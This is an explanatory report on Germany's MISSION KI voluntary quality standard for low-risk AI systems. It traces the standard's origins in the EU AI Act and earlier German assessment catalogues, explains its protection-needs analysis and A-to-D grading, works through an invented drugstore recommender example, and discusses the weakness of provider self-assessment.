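# The MISSION KI quality standard for low-risk AI systems

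## Background: the AI Act's risk levels and the earlier assessment methods

The MISSION KI Quality Standard for Low-Risk AI is a voluntary German procedure for checking the quality of AI systems that fall below the high-risk threshold of the European Union's AI Act. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, normally carries out the assessment. It describes the system and its use, works out how much harm a failure could do, rates the system on six quality dimensions such as transparency and reliability, and gives it a pass or a fail. MISSION KI, a federally funded initiative that the German academy acatech ran from 2023 to 2025, presented the standard in November 2025. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists start-ups and small and medium-sized companies as the standard's main audience.

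### What the AI Act demands at each risk level

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels by how people use them. Prohibited practices are the highest level. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026.

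The next level covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if they meet binding requirements on matters such as risk management, data governance, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. According to the European Commission, AI in a robot, a drone or a medical device always counts as high-risk when the law on that product already requires a third-party check. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment of May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

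At the third level, the Act imposes only transparency duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. All other AI systems are minimal risk, and the Act places no obligations on them. Most AI systems belong to this level, and SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) gives spam filters and recommender systems as examples.

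Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service chatbot and a product recommender. The Act requires the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine and its output to carry the machine-readable mark. It imposes no duties on the recommender. It also doesn't require anyone to test whether the chatbot's answers are right, or whether the recommender works worse for some customers than for others. Other laws, especially data protection law, still apply to both. If the shop used a similar ranking method to sort job applicants, that system would be high-risk. MISSION KI's term "low-risk", which is not a class in the Act, covers both the chatbot and the recommender.

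For systems like these, the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct. *Article 95*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the EU countries and the AI Office (the Commission's unit for supervising AI) to encourage codes under which providers of systems that are not high-risk take on some or all of the high-risk requirements. A second kind of code may cover any AI system and go beyond those requirements to address environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design, the protection of vulnerable people, and the "applicable elements" of the EU's ethics guidelines. Such codes need clear objectives and indicators to measure whether they are met. A single company or an industry association can write a code. The authorities must also consider the needs of small companies. The article gives providers no legal advantage for following a code and includes no method for checking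 whether they do.

### Voluntary standards, harmonised standards and certificates

The MISSION KI standard is voluntary, so it has less legal force than the word "standard" can suggest. It binds only those who choose to use it or whose customers write it into a contract, whereas a law binds everyone within its scope and authorities can punish a breach.

A harmonised European standard sits between the two. The EU's official standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write it at the Commission's request, and companies do not have to follow it. But once the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard, a high-risk system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI Act depends heavily on these standards, and they are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and, according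 to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, was published in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

Meeting the MISSION KI standard does not give a system a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This hardly matters for a recommender, since the Act sets no quality requirements for it. It matters more for a company whose system might later be classed as high-risk, because passing under the MISSION KI standard would not count as compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements.

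A certificate is a written confirmation by an independent body that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Only some voluntary standards lead to certificates. A provider that assesses itself issues its own declaration, which no outsider has confirmed. External validation is optional under the MISSION KI standard.

### The ethics guidelines of 2019

The content of the standard goes back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission had appointed, published in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements:

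- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

According to the OECD, the guidelines are the basis of the MISSION KI standard and also fed into the AI Act's requirements. Five of the guidelines' seven requirements carry over recognisably into the standard's six quality dimensions, with robustness and safety split into reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. The other two, accountability and societal and environmental well-being, have no dimensions of their own.

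The guidelines were always hard to apply, because an assessor cannot tick off an instruction like "be transparent". In July 2020 the expert group added ALTAI, a self-assessment list of questions for companies to think through, but in the view of the German cyber security office, auditors cannot formally check the answers. Three German methods developed over the next two years were meant to make the principles checkable, and all three became sources for MISSION KI's assessment catalogue.

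### Auditing a cloud service: AIC4

The earliest of these assessment methods is the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, which Germany's cyber security authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), published on 2 February 2021. It applies to cloud services that use machine learning. The accompanying web page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, lists seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The criteria cover a service's development, testing, validation and operation.

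AIC4 extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for secure cloud computing, and takes C5's contents as given. For instance, one C5 criterion requires a cloud provider to have systematic risk management. The matching AIC4 criterion adds that it must cover attacks specific to AI, such as extracting training data from a model.

AIC4 audits follow the C5 pattern. An independent auditor issues an attestation under ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance work (Rödl & Partner, 2025). BDO's *BSI C5* distinguishes two types of C5 report. In a Type 1 report the auditor judges the design of the provider's controls, and in a Type 2 report whether those controls worked over a period of time. The report is detailed and contains no score or grade. The cloud customer reads it and decides whether the service is secure enough for its purpose.

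Readers of an AIC4 report must judge a lot for themselves. For explainability, the provider must analyse how explainable its service needs to be and take the measures that analysis calls for, so two providers can both satisfy the criterion while offering very different amounts of explanation. BSI states that the existence of a report does not mean that robustness, data quality or bias are adequate for a given use. It neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports. Because BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions, AIC4 covers bias only where bias affects information security. AIC4 does not assess whether a system treats people fairly or whether the service processes personal data lawfully.

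AIC4 is still in use in 2026, but BSI has decided not to update it while international work on test criteria is still changing. The catalogue therefore still doesn't focus explicitly on reinforcement learning, which is now a routine part of training chatbots and which BSI had meant to address in a revision. In May 2026 KPMG was still selling AIC4 audits to clients that already held a valid C5 attestation. Its page calls this "AIC4 certification", but BSI says no certification procedure for AIC4 exists. BSI has meanwhile turned to sector-specific AI criteria for finance and public administration, which usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* summarises.

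### Arguing from risk: the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue

Five months after AIC4, in July 2021, the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) released a much broader method. Its English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), is a catalogue of about 160 pages written with the University of Bonn. It covers any machine learning application, whether or not it runs in the cloud, and has six dimensions adapted from the expert group's requirements: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The catalogue divides each dimension into risk areas. Reliability has five, including performance on ordinary inputs, robustness to corrupted or manipulated inputs, and the handling of inputs the system should never have received.

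The assessment begins with a protection needs analysis (*Schutzbedarfsanalyse*, translated in the English edition as "protection requirements analysis"). The idea comes from *IT-Grundschutz*, BSI's established method for baseline IT security. For each dimension, the assessor estimates how much damage a malfunction could do and sets the protection need at low, medium or high. In the fairness dimension, a system that grants visas or decides on credit has a high need. Speech-to-text software has a medium need because it processes input from a person. A factory system that neither handles personal data nor noticeably affects people may have a low need, in which case the assessor can skip the fairness dimension.

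Reliability is the one exception, because its protection need can never be low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if a malfunction did no harm, not even lost earnings or reputational damage, the application's quality would be irrelevant and a generator of random outputs could replace it. They add that the other dimensions assume the system works to some minimum degree, so there is little point in asking how well it explains its results if those results are noise. The MISSION KI standard keeps this rule.

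For every dimension with a medium or high need, the assessor then works down through the risk areas:

1. Identify the risks in this particular use and set objectives, which state what residual risk (the risk left over after protective measures) is acceptable.
2. Turn the objectives into criteria, with numbers where possible, and justify both the choice of metric and the target range.
3. Document the measures that address the risks, sorted by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the software around it, or its operation.
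4. Argue, from the measures and test results, that the system meets the criteria.

The results for each risk area are then combined into a result for each dimension, and these lead to a final judgement across all six dimensions. This last step is needed because the dimensions can conflict. For example, publishing more about a model makes it more transparent but may also help attackers.

The catalogue sets no fixed thresholds, on the grounds that any number strict enough for one application would be too lax or too restrictive for another, as in machine translation. The BLEU score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, and Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI recommends at least 35 for social media posts but at least 45 for medical letters. Each assessment therefore sets its own thresholds, and the outcome is a reasoned argument without a grade.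 An unmet criterion does not automatically mean failure, provided the gap is within reasonable limits and a trade-off with another dimension makes it unavoidable.

Developers can use the catalogue to write their own documentation, which an expert then checks for plausibility, completeness and appropriateness. An independent assessor can also run new tests, which gives more assurance than relying on the developer's. The catalogue was still free to download from Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* page in December 2025. Its method has aged reasonably well, but its legal references are outdated because they point to the Commission's draft of April 2021 rather than the Act as adopted and since amended.

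### Grading from A to G: VDE SPEC 90012

The last of the three, VDE SPEC 90012, came from VDE, Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, in April 2022. Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the work, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote the document, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, with a project group from companies such as BASF, Siemens, SAP and TÜV Süd and from several universities. A VDE SPEC is lighter than a full standard. A consortium writes it, and the rules do not require every interested party to be represented.

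Its method, VCIO, comes from *From Principles to Practice*, an April 2020 report by the AI Ethics Impact Group, which brought VDE together with the Bertelsmann foundation. The letters stand for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels of a tree. A value is a general concern such as transparency, and criteria define what fulfilling that value means. Since nobody can usually see directly whether a system meets a criterion, indicators serve as signs of it, and observables are the conditions an assessor can check. Somebody has to decide what counts at each step, because the levels do not follow logically from one another. *From Principles to Practice* acknowledges that these decisions are normative.

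The VDE document has five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Under transparency, for example, the first criterion is the documentation of data sets, and its first indicator is whether the origin of the data is documented. A system gets an A if structured datasheets describe in detail who collected the data, how they did so and what happened to it afterwards. The grade is lower for patchy datasheets, lower again for unstructured notes, and lower still for general remarks about origin. A system with no documentation gets a G. Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project, told VDE (2022) that the scale imitates the energy labels on household appliances.

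To grade a whole value, the assessor converts each indicator's letter into penalty points, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The assessor then takes the rounded average, first across the indicators of each criterion and then across the criteria, leaving out indicators that do not apply. Two kinds of indicators can override the average. Some are necessary conditions, and a G on one of these gives the whole criterion a G. Others are sufficient conditions. For example, if the data set provably contains no personal data, the criterion on protecting personal data gets an A regardless of the other indicators.

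An awkward side effect of averaging is that a good score on the data origin indicator is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good grade. Suppose a provider has no record of where its data came from (6 points) but has fully analysed the data's characteristics (0 points). The average is 3, which is a D for data documentation. If the other three transparency criteria all earn an A, the overall average is 0.75, which rounds to 1, and the product can show a B for transparency.

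More important for what came later, Hauschke and Hildebrandt deliberately made the grades independent of the risk a product poses. They set no minimum level, but customers, companies or public bodies can demand one, such as a B for privacy. The document also doesn't restrict who may carry out the rating. A supplier may prove the grades for its own component, and the company that builds the component into its product may adopt them without a further check. Version 1.0 is still current, and in July 2026 VDE continued to present it as a building block of its work on trust in AI.

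### What a small company still lacked

A ten-person firm that sells a product recommender to online shops may have a customer who wants evidence that the product works properly. AIC4 would provide the most credible evidence, because an outsider vouches for it. But the firm would first need a C5 attestation for its whole cloud service and then a second audit, and the resulting report would be about security. AIC4 does not apply if the recommender runs on the shop's own servers.

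The firm could start using the Fraunhofer catalogue immediately, at no charge, and drop whatever is irrelevant to its product. It would still have to cover fairness and reliability. By the catalogue's definition, fairness has a medium protection need here because a recommender that works from people's purchases processes input from persons, and reliability always has at least a medium need. These two dimensions contain seven risk areas, each with its own risk analysis, criteria, measures and closing argument. The firm would also have to choose its own metrics and defend its own thresholds, which takes expertise that a firm of ten may not have. The customer would receive a long argument that is hard to compare with a competitor's.

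VDE SPEC 90012 solves that last problem with ready-made questions and graded answers, which let a customer compare two products at a glance. However, its stated scope is products that need "a particularly demanding level of trust", and the firm cannot tell from it whether a C for fairness is adequate for recommending shoes or means the product needs more work.

The Fraunhofer method can therefore establish how much quality a use requires, but it has no common scale for expressing it. The VDE method provides that scale but no way to decide how much quality is enough. MISSION KI's catalogue combines the two by using the protection needs analysis to set the grade a system must reach and a VCIO tree to determine the grade it gets.

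## From a planned AI label to a published standard, 2023 to 2025

Work towards that catalogue began on 15 May 2023, when Volker Wissing, then Germany's Federal Minister for Digital and Transport, launched the National Initiative for AI-based Transformation to the Data Economy. Six months later it took the name MISSION KI. According to acatech's *Wissing launches initiative for AI innovations "Made in Germany"* (2023), the initiative had until the end of 2025 to complete three tasks. The first was to connect data spaces, shared systems through which companies and public bodies exchange data on agreed terms. The second was to make it easier to found and grow AI companies, since Germany was strong in basic research but most successful AI products came from large American firms. The third was to develop and try out methods for testing AI, with the goal of uniform quality and testing standards.

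The academy acatech set up and ran the initiative with 32 million euros from the federal government. Its later project page gives 32.5 million euros and names a different funder, the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation, which had taken over digital policy in 2025. Both figures cover all three tasks, including a fellowship for start-up founders and public exhibition spaces on AI. acatech does not say how much of this went to the standard.

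### The label announced in November 2023

At an AI conference in Mainz on 24 November 2023, Wissing announced that six organisations would develop and try out quality standards for AI as the basis for a voluntary German quality label. The launch announcement in May had not mentioned a label. acatech's German press release called it a *Gütesiegel*, the ordinary term for a mark of quality that a company can show on its product. acatech expected the label to give consumers and business customers a reason to trust AI systems whose workings they could not see. It also planned a centre in Kaiserslautern to try out test methods on real applications and help establish the label, and one in Berlin where the public could experience AI.

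The six partners were VDE, Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and CertifAI. VDE and Fraunhofer IAIS had each produced one of the earlier assessment methods. PwC is an auditing and consulting firm, and the other three specialise in testing or certifying AI. The ministry and acatech commissioned the work, according to VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023). Maximilian Poretschkin, the first author of the Fraunhofer catalogue, said the catalogue would be one of the foundations, as quoted in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023).

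This choice of partners gave the project people with practical experience of assessing AI systems. It also meant that organisations that sell assessments were writing a standard that could increase demand for their services. Fraunhofer IAIS, for instance, advertises such services in *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*.

The people behind the project gave somewhat different reasons for it. Wissing's were about industrial policy. EU negotiators were still two weeks from a political agreement on the AI Act, and he wanted rules that left room for innovation instead of banning technologies. He argued that "AI made in Germany" could become an advantage abroad if German companies could more easily bring safe, high-quality systems to market. Manfred Rauhmeier, acatech's managing director, wanted a fair balance between innovation and regulation, and a result that was usable, proportionate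 and adaptable. Hendrik Reese, who led the project at PwC, hoped common standards would let companies compete on comparable terms and, ideally, get their products to market sooner.

VDE also argued that a label could set minimum requirements for systems that are not high-risk, because the AI Act would regulate high-risk systems in detail but require only transparency from the rest. Of the arguments for the label, this one is closest to the standard that eventually appeared. VDE presented it as a further benefit, so the 2023 plan does not seem to have limited the label to systems below the high-risk threshold.

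These aims were hard to combine. Consumers have little reason to trust a label unless products can fail to earn it and someone other than the manufacturer checks them. Meeting these conditions takes time and money, but the initiative also wanted to help start-ups reach the market faster.

### From label to minimum standard

A year later, the project described its goal differently. On 29 November 2024, its deputy head, Simon Boffen, presented MISSION KI at a workshop in Berlin. On his slide about trustworthy AI, he announced a voluntary *Mindeststandard*, or minimum standard, and did not mention a label. The slide appears in *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024) from DKE, the German standards body for electrical engineering. The project still planned to test the standard on real AI applications.

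A minimum standard sets minimum requirements and a method for checking whether a system meets them. A label also needs somebody to decide which products may carry it, act against misuse, and withdraw it when a product changes for the worse. VDE had already spoken of minimum requirements in 2023. The later standard kept that idea but left out the label that customers would have seen.

Fraunhofer IAIS's undated services page mixes the old and new wording, with a heading about a "voluntary AI quality label" above a paragraph about a "voluntary minimum quality standard". The paragraph says that the standard specifically addresses low-risk systems, and it still lists CertifAI as a partner. This suggests that the project had narrowed its scope before CertifAI left. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release of 26 November 2025, no longer used the word "minimum". It named five partners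 and did not explain why CertifAI was no longer among them.

There is no sign that MISSION KI ever issued the label. VDE's and the OECD's accounts of the finished standard don't mention one or explain why the plan changed. One conjecture is that the reason was money, since federal funding ended in December 2025 and a label needs an organisation to run it for as long as products carry it. Another is that the finished standard lets providers assess themselves, and a national quality label based on self-assessment would have been hard to defend.

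Most of the Berlin workshop was about a more ambitious idea, automating the testing of AI. Philipp Heß of MISSION KI described how this could work with "SMART standards", which state requirements in a form that software can read. A test platform would take a requirement from the standard, run a matching test tool on the AI model, and compare the measured value with the required one. Achim Meyer, also of MISSION KI, pointed out that a provider could then repeat the checks each time it retrained its model. He proposed running them inside a data space, so the provider would not have to hand its model to a third party.

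Heß also listed the obstacles. Software can check a requirement only if it is unambiguous and measurable, and the platform would have to combine automated measurements with checks that only people can do. For example, someone who understands the system's use still has to judge whether a data set's documentation is detailed enough. The workshop slides list the minimum standard as MISSION KI's contribution to a first trial. The field of use and the AI system were still to be announced. A year later, VDE described a portal that guides companies through the assessment step by step, but did not mention machine-readable requirements.

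### Trials on medical systems

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) was not one of the six partners, but it ran the centre in Kaiserslautern and did much of the practical testing. It developed quality criteria and test methods for checking whether systems met the minimum standard. DFKI's *TrustifAI*, the page on this work, lists five fields in which it tried them out:

- detecting skin cancer in dermatoscopic images, which are magnified pictures of the skin
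- identifying risks before a patient is intubated for surgery, using medical video
- supporting decisions on tumour treatment
- forecasting demand and planning for ambulance services
- training therapists in psychotherapeutic outpatient clinics

DFKI does not report any results there. It gives no grades for the five applications, identifies no criteria that proved unworkable, and describes no changes to the standard resulting from the trials. DFKI's *SkinDoc* (2025) presents a related system that evaluates skin lesions and explains its evaluation. A demonstrator went on permanent display at the initiative's Berlin centre on 28 January 2025. The exhibit shows visitors what such software does but provides no evidence of how the software would perform under the standard.

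At least three of the five applications would probably be high-risk if a company put them on the market. Software that detects skin cancer, flags intubation risks or supports tumour treatment is likely to need the third-party check that makes a medical device high-risk under the AI Act. ALAIT (2024), an Austrian project on trust in AI, notes that medical devices generally fall into the Act's high-risk category. It assigns its own highest risk level to the medical context it examined, because errors there can threaten lives.

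The other two are less clear. The Act lists dispatching emergency services as a high-risk purpose, but forecasting how many ambulances a district will need is a different task. Training software for therapists could be high-risk if it graded the trainees, but probably not if it only gave them practice.

Such cases can still be useful for assessing a standard for low-risk systems. The protection need is separate from the AI Act's risk class, so a system below the high-risk threshold can have a high protection need in one dimension and face the strictest requirements there. Medical applications are a demanding test of those requirements. If a specialised research centre cannot produce the evidence a criterion requires, a ten-person firm probably can't either, and the criterion needs rewriting.

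Medical cases are much less useful for finding out whether the standard suits its main audience. The protection needs analysis should spare harmless systems most of the work, and applications in which almost every failure matters hardly test whether it does. DFKI's researchers also know far more about testing AI than most small companies do, so a start-up cannot learn from their experience whether it could complete the assessment alone or how many days it would take. Because DFKI was trying out methods it had developed, even good results would need independent confirmation. A better test would have been to let several small firms assess their own chatbots and recommenders, and then have outsiders repeat the assessments to see whether the grades matched.

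### Signs of an earlier pass rule

The OECD's catalogue entry contains the clearest evidence of an earlier version of the procedure. It combines two descriptions without dating them separately. One describes the November 2025 standard. The other uses the project's earlier terms, with "minimum standard" for the whole and "values" for the quality dimensions. Its examples of suitable applications are electricity distribution, product recommendations and medical diagnosis, which fit the broader scope of the early plans better than a standard limited to low-risk systems.

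The two descriptions share a basic design, with the same six dimensions, a protection needs analysis and a VCIO tree for rating the system. In the older text, internal or external auditors evaluate the system, while the newer one describes a self-assessment with optional external validation. To pass under the older text, a system must reach a target for each value, whereas the newer one sets a minimum for each criterion within a value.

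The second difference could decide whether a system passes. The older text lists documentation, explainability and external communication as criteria under transparency. Suppose a system needs a B and gets an A for documentation, an A for external communication and a D for explainability. If the transparency grade is an average, as it would be in VDE SPEC 90012, the system gets a B and passes. If each criterion has a minimum grade, the system fails because of its D for explainability.

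However, the older text does not explain how the criteria grades combine into a grade for the value. It may be a loose summary of the rule that MISSION KI later published in full. Without a dated draft that sets out the earlier calculation, it is unclear whether MISSION KI tightened the rule or only described it more precisely.

### The presentation in Berlin

The five remaining partners presented the standard and its test portal at the AI Quality & Governance Day in Berlin in November 2025. Nora Dörr, who managed the project at VDE, said that start-ups and smaller companies had limited staff and money for bringing AI systems to market. In her view, the standard would help them develop and market their systems, because it shows them where they can improve a system and lets them demonstrate its quality.

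The intended audience for the evidence had changed since 2023. The label was meant to reassure anyone who used an AI product, including consumers. The standard produces a test report, which VDE expects companies to use in bids for contracts and in talks with investors, customers and regulators. Public buyers could also use the criteria to compare competing products. The report is more informative than a label, but it mainly helps people with the time and knowledge to read it.

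MISSION KI ended in December 2025. By February 2026, VDE was offering to help companies evaluate their AI systems, as it announced in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

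## The standard of November 2025: what it requires and how an assessment runs

An assessment under the published standard has seven steps. The provider describes the use case, analyses the protection needs, rates the system against a catalogue, documents tests and other evidence, validates the findings, writes a report, and then monitors for changes that would invalidate the result. The main source for this description is the OECD's catalogue entry, which outlines the procedure but does not give the full list of observables, the checkable statements at the lowest level of the VCIO tree.

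### The six quality dimensions and their criteria

The six quality dimensions contain 15 criteria in total. The OECD lists these in the part of its entry that still uses the project's earlier terms, so the final standard may word some differently. The checks in the table are illustrations, not the standard's own observables. Most follow VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026), which explains what to look at in each area. The cybersecurity check comes from BSI's AIC4 catalogue, one of the standard's sources, and the transparency check comes from an example the OECD gives.

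| Quality dimension | Criteria | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety | Given incomplete or slightly altered inputs, does the system still produce sensible results, or else stop in a controlled way and tell the user? |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to AI-specific attacks | Does the provider's risk management cover attacks aimed at the AI itself? |
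| Data quality, protection and governance | Data quality and integrity; protection of personal data; protection of proprietary data; data access | Did several people label the same training examples, so that the provider can spot mistakes? |
| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | Do results for different groups of users show that the system puts one of them at a disadvantage? |
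| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability and interpretability; external communication | Can an operator find out why the system made a particular decision? |
| Human oversight and control | Human capacity to act; human supervision | Can a person step in while the system is running? |

Some criteria fall under unexpected dimensions. Accessibility is part of non-discrimination, so a chatbot that answers everyone equally well can still do badly on that dimension if blind customers cannot use it with a screen reader. Human oversight, according to VDE, includes the principle that the technology must not manipulate people. For a product recommender, this principle probably matters more than the ability to intervene, because nobody reviews each suggestion before a customer sees it.

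The dimensions also overlap. VDE notes that non-discrimination is closely linked to data quality and reliability. If a recommender's training data contains few purchases by older customers, this gap could lower the grades for data quality, bias and performance. A provider that misses the gap could get all three grades wrong.

### Use case description and protection needs

The use case description covers the system's intended purpose, main components, interfaces with other systems and operating setting. VDE adds the system's limitations and important aspects of how the provider manages data.

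The provider judges everything that follows against this description, so its wording matters. A chatbot for "questions about orders and delivery" can do little harm with a wrong answer. A chatbot for "customer questions" at an online pharmacy might have to tell someone whether two medicines are safe together. A narrow description therefore tends to lower the protection needs, which is legitimate as long as the provider keeps the chatbot to that use.

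The protection needs analysis comes next and works much as it does in the catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues. The provider normally rates each need as high, moderate or low, and can leave out all or part of a dimension under conditions defined in the analysis.

The OECD illustrates this with an AI system that optimises the distribution of electricity. Non-discrimination matters little there because the system bases its decisions on technical parameters. Transparency is central because operators and regulators must be able to check why the system sent power where it did.

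Non-discrimination could still matter in this example. If power runs short and the system chooses which districts to cut off, purely technical parameters could lead it to cut off the same neighbourhoods every time, for instance those with the oldest cables. VDE's description of non-discrimination also covers indirect disadvantage, so the provider can safely set the dimension aside only after considering shortages. A system that works as a safety component of the electricity supply would also be high-risk under the AI Act, and therefore outside the standard's intended scope.

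Every assessment must include reliability, as the Fraunhofer catalogue also requires, because the other dimensions mean little if the system does not work. A small provider therefore needs some evidence that its system does its job, however harmless the system is.

### Grades, evidence and the pass rule

The provider then works through the assessment catalogue and grades each observable from A, the strongest fulfilment, to D, which means the system does not meet the requirement. The grades depend on what the provider has analysed, which measures it has put in place and, where relevant, whether it has explicitly accepted the residual risk.

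Accepting a residual risk means documenting a known weakness and deciding to tolerate it. A recommender, for example, has little information about new customers. The provider could measure how poor its suggestions are for them, show bestsellers instead, and record that it accepts the remaining errors. If another provider showed bestsellers without having examined the problem, its system would behave the same way, but it would have less evidence to support a good grade. The grades therefore partly reflect how carefully the provider has dealt with a risk.

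Every grade should rest on documentation that others can check. Depending on the observable, this might be a description of the training data, a written procedure or the result of a technical test. The test portal is meant to make this easier. It guides the provider through the assessment, stores the documentation and gives access to a collection of technical assessment tools. The portal is open source and its code is on GitHub, so a company with the right skills can inspect or adapt it.

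The provider combines the grades of the observables into one grade per criterion and compares it with the minimum that follows from the protection need. A high need requires an A. The system passes only if every criterion reaches its minimum. The OECD does not give the minimum grades for moderate and low needs, or the formula for combining observables.

That formula can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a criterion with a high protection need, which requires an A, has three observables that the provider grades A, A and B. If the standard averages grades as VDE SPEC 90012 does, with 0 points for an A and 1 for a B, the result is 0.33, which rounds to an A, and the system passes. If the weakest observable sets the grade, the criterion gets a B and the system fails. Averaging would therefore make the requirement considerably more lenient, because a criterion could get an A without an A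 on every observable.

Before writing the report, the provider validates its findings, optionally with outside help. Even a firm of ten could ask a colleague who did not build the system to check the grades. The standard comes with a template for the report. According to VDE, the report shows how far the system meets the requirements and where the provider could improve it.

### An invented example: a recommender for an online drugstore

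In this invented example, a small firm sells an online drugstore a recommender system that suggests products based on customers' past purchases. The table lists one criterion from each dimension and the protection need the firm might assign to it.

| Criterion | Protection need | Reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and robustness | Moderate | Poor suggestions cost sales and annoy customers but do no lasting harm | A |
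| Resistance to AI-specific attacks | Moderate | A seller could use fake purchases to push its own products | A |
| Protection of personal data | High | Purchases can reveal a pregnancy or an illness | A |
| Avoidance of unjustified bias | Moderate | The system could steer some groups towards dearer products | A |
| Explainability and interpretability | Low | Customers can easily ignore a suggestion | A |
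| Human capacity to act | Low | Customers can search the shop without the recommender | A |

The grades are all As because an A meets any minimum, whereas it is unclear from the OECD's description whether a B would be enough for a moderate or low need. The system passes if each of the other nine criteria also gets an A or is excluded under the conditions in the protection needs analysis.

Even the A for performance requires the firm to define a target. VDE describes reliable output as correct when compared with a known truth or a defined target, and no list of correct suggestions exists for a drugstore's customers. The firm might choose the share of suggestions that customers click on, or the share that they buy and keep. The choice affects the grade, because a recommender that promotes eye-catching products of poor quality could do well on clicks and badly on purchases kept. The firm also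 needs a fallback. If the recommender breaks down, the shop can show its bestsellers, so the failure does no permanent damage.

For personal data, the firm has a rule to delete purchase histories after 12 months, a log of the deletions, and a test in which a colleague tried and failed to identify customers from the stored data. It gives itself an A for this criterion. Then an engineer notices that the histories were never deleted from the backup copies, and the firm lowers the grade to B. The quality of the suggestions and the other grades have not changed, but the system fails because the need is high and a high need requires an A.

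The obvious remedy is to delete the old data from the backups as well, check that this works and grade the criterion again. The firm could also make customers safer by no longer using purchases of health products. It would then have a different system to assess, perhaps with a lower protection need for personal data.

The firm could also leave the system as it is and lower its rating of the protection need to moderate. If a B is enough for a moderate need, the system would then pass, even though the old purchase histories would still be in the backups.

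### What a pass means

The OECD calls the overall outcome a pass/fail plausibility check. A pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate for the protection needs the provider identified. An older version of the OECD's entry described a successful test as confirmation that a system fulfils the necessary quality standards. The weaker wording fits the procedure better, because a reader of the documents can judge whether a measure is sensible but often can't tell whether it works in practice.

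The standard does not quantify residual risk. The drugstore would not learn from a pass how likely a data leak is, or how often the recommender makes a useless suggestion. Two recommenders with quite different error rates could both pass if each firm's measures were adequate for the needs it had identified. Companies can use the standard to demonstrate that they looked for problems and took reasonable steps against them. VDE's claim that they can use it to demonstrate the safety and reliability of their AI applications is true only in this limited sense.

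A pass also covers only the system assessed, not the company's other work. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that it is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. A customer could reasonably ask a supplier to meet both standards.

The result applies only to the version of the system that the provider assessed. It becomes invalid if the intended purpose changes, if the provider significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions shift materially. One such shift is drift, in which the data the system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. For example, the drugstore's recommender might have been trained on purchases made before a pandemic and then be used by customers who mainly want masks and disinfectant.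 The standard includes guidance on monitoring to help providers notice such changes.

"Materially" and "significantly" leave room for interpretation. Many recommenders retrain every night on the latest purchases. A pass would last only a day if each retrained model counted as a new version, but if routine retraining never counted, the model could become very different from the one the firm tested. A sensible provider would set limits in advance, for example by repeating the most important tests after each retraining and reopening the assessment when a result falls below a fixed value.

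Chatbots pose a further difficulty because many run on another company's language model. If that company updates the model, the chatbot may answer differently even though its provider has not changed its own code. The provider may find out only if it keeps testing.

### The objection to self-assessment

The main objection to the standard is that the provider sets its own protection needs, awards its own grades and benefits from the result. VDE's English press release describes the procedure as "independently executable", which a reader could easily mistake for independent testing. The German version, from VDE (2025), uses *selbstständig durchführbar*, meaning that a company can carry it out by itself.

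Requiring evidence limits how far a provider can inflate its grades. To justify the A, the firm in the example needs a log or similar proof that it deletes old data, and faking that would be fraud. But the requirement only works if somebody outside the firm looks at the evidence, or if the firm expects that somebody might. The OECD mentions no duty to publish the report or to give customers the documents behind it.

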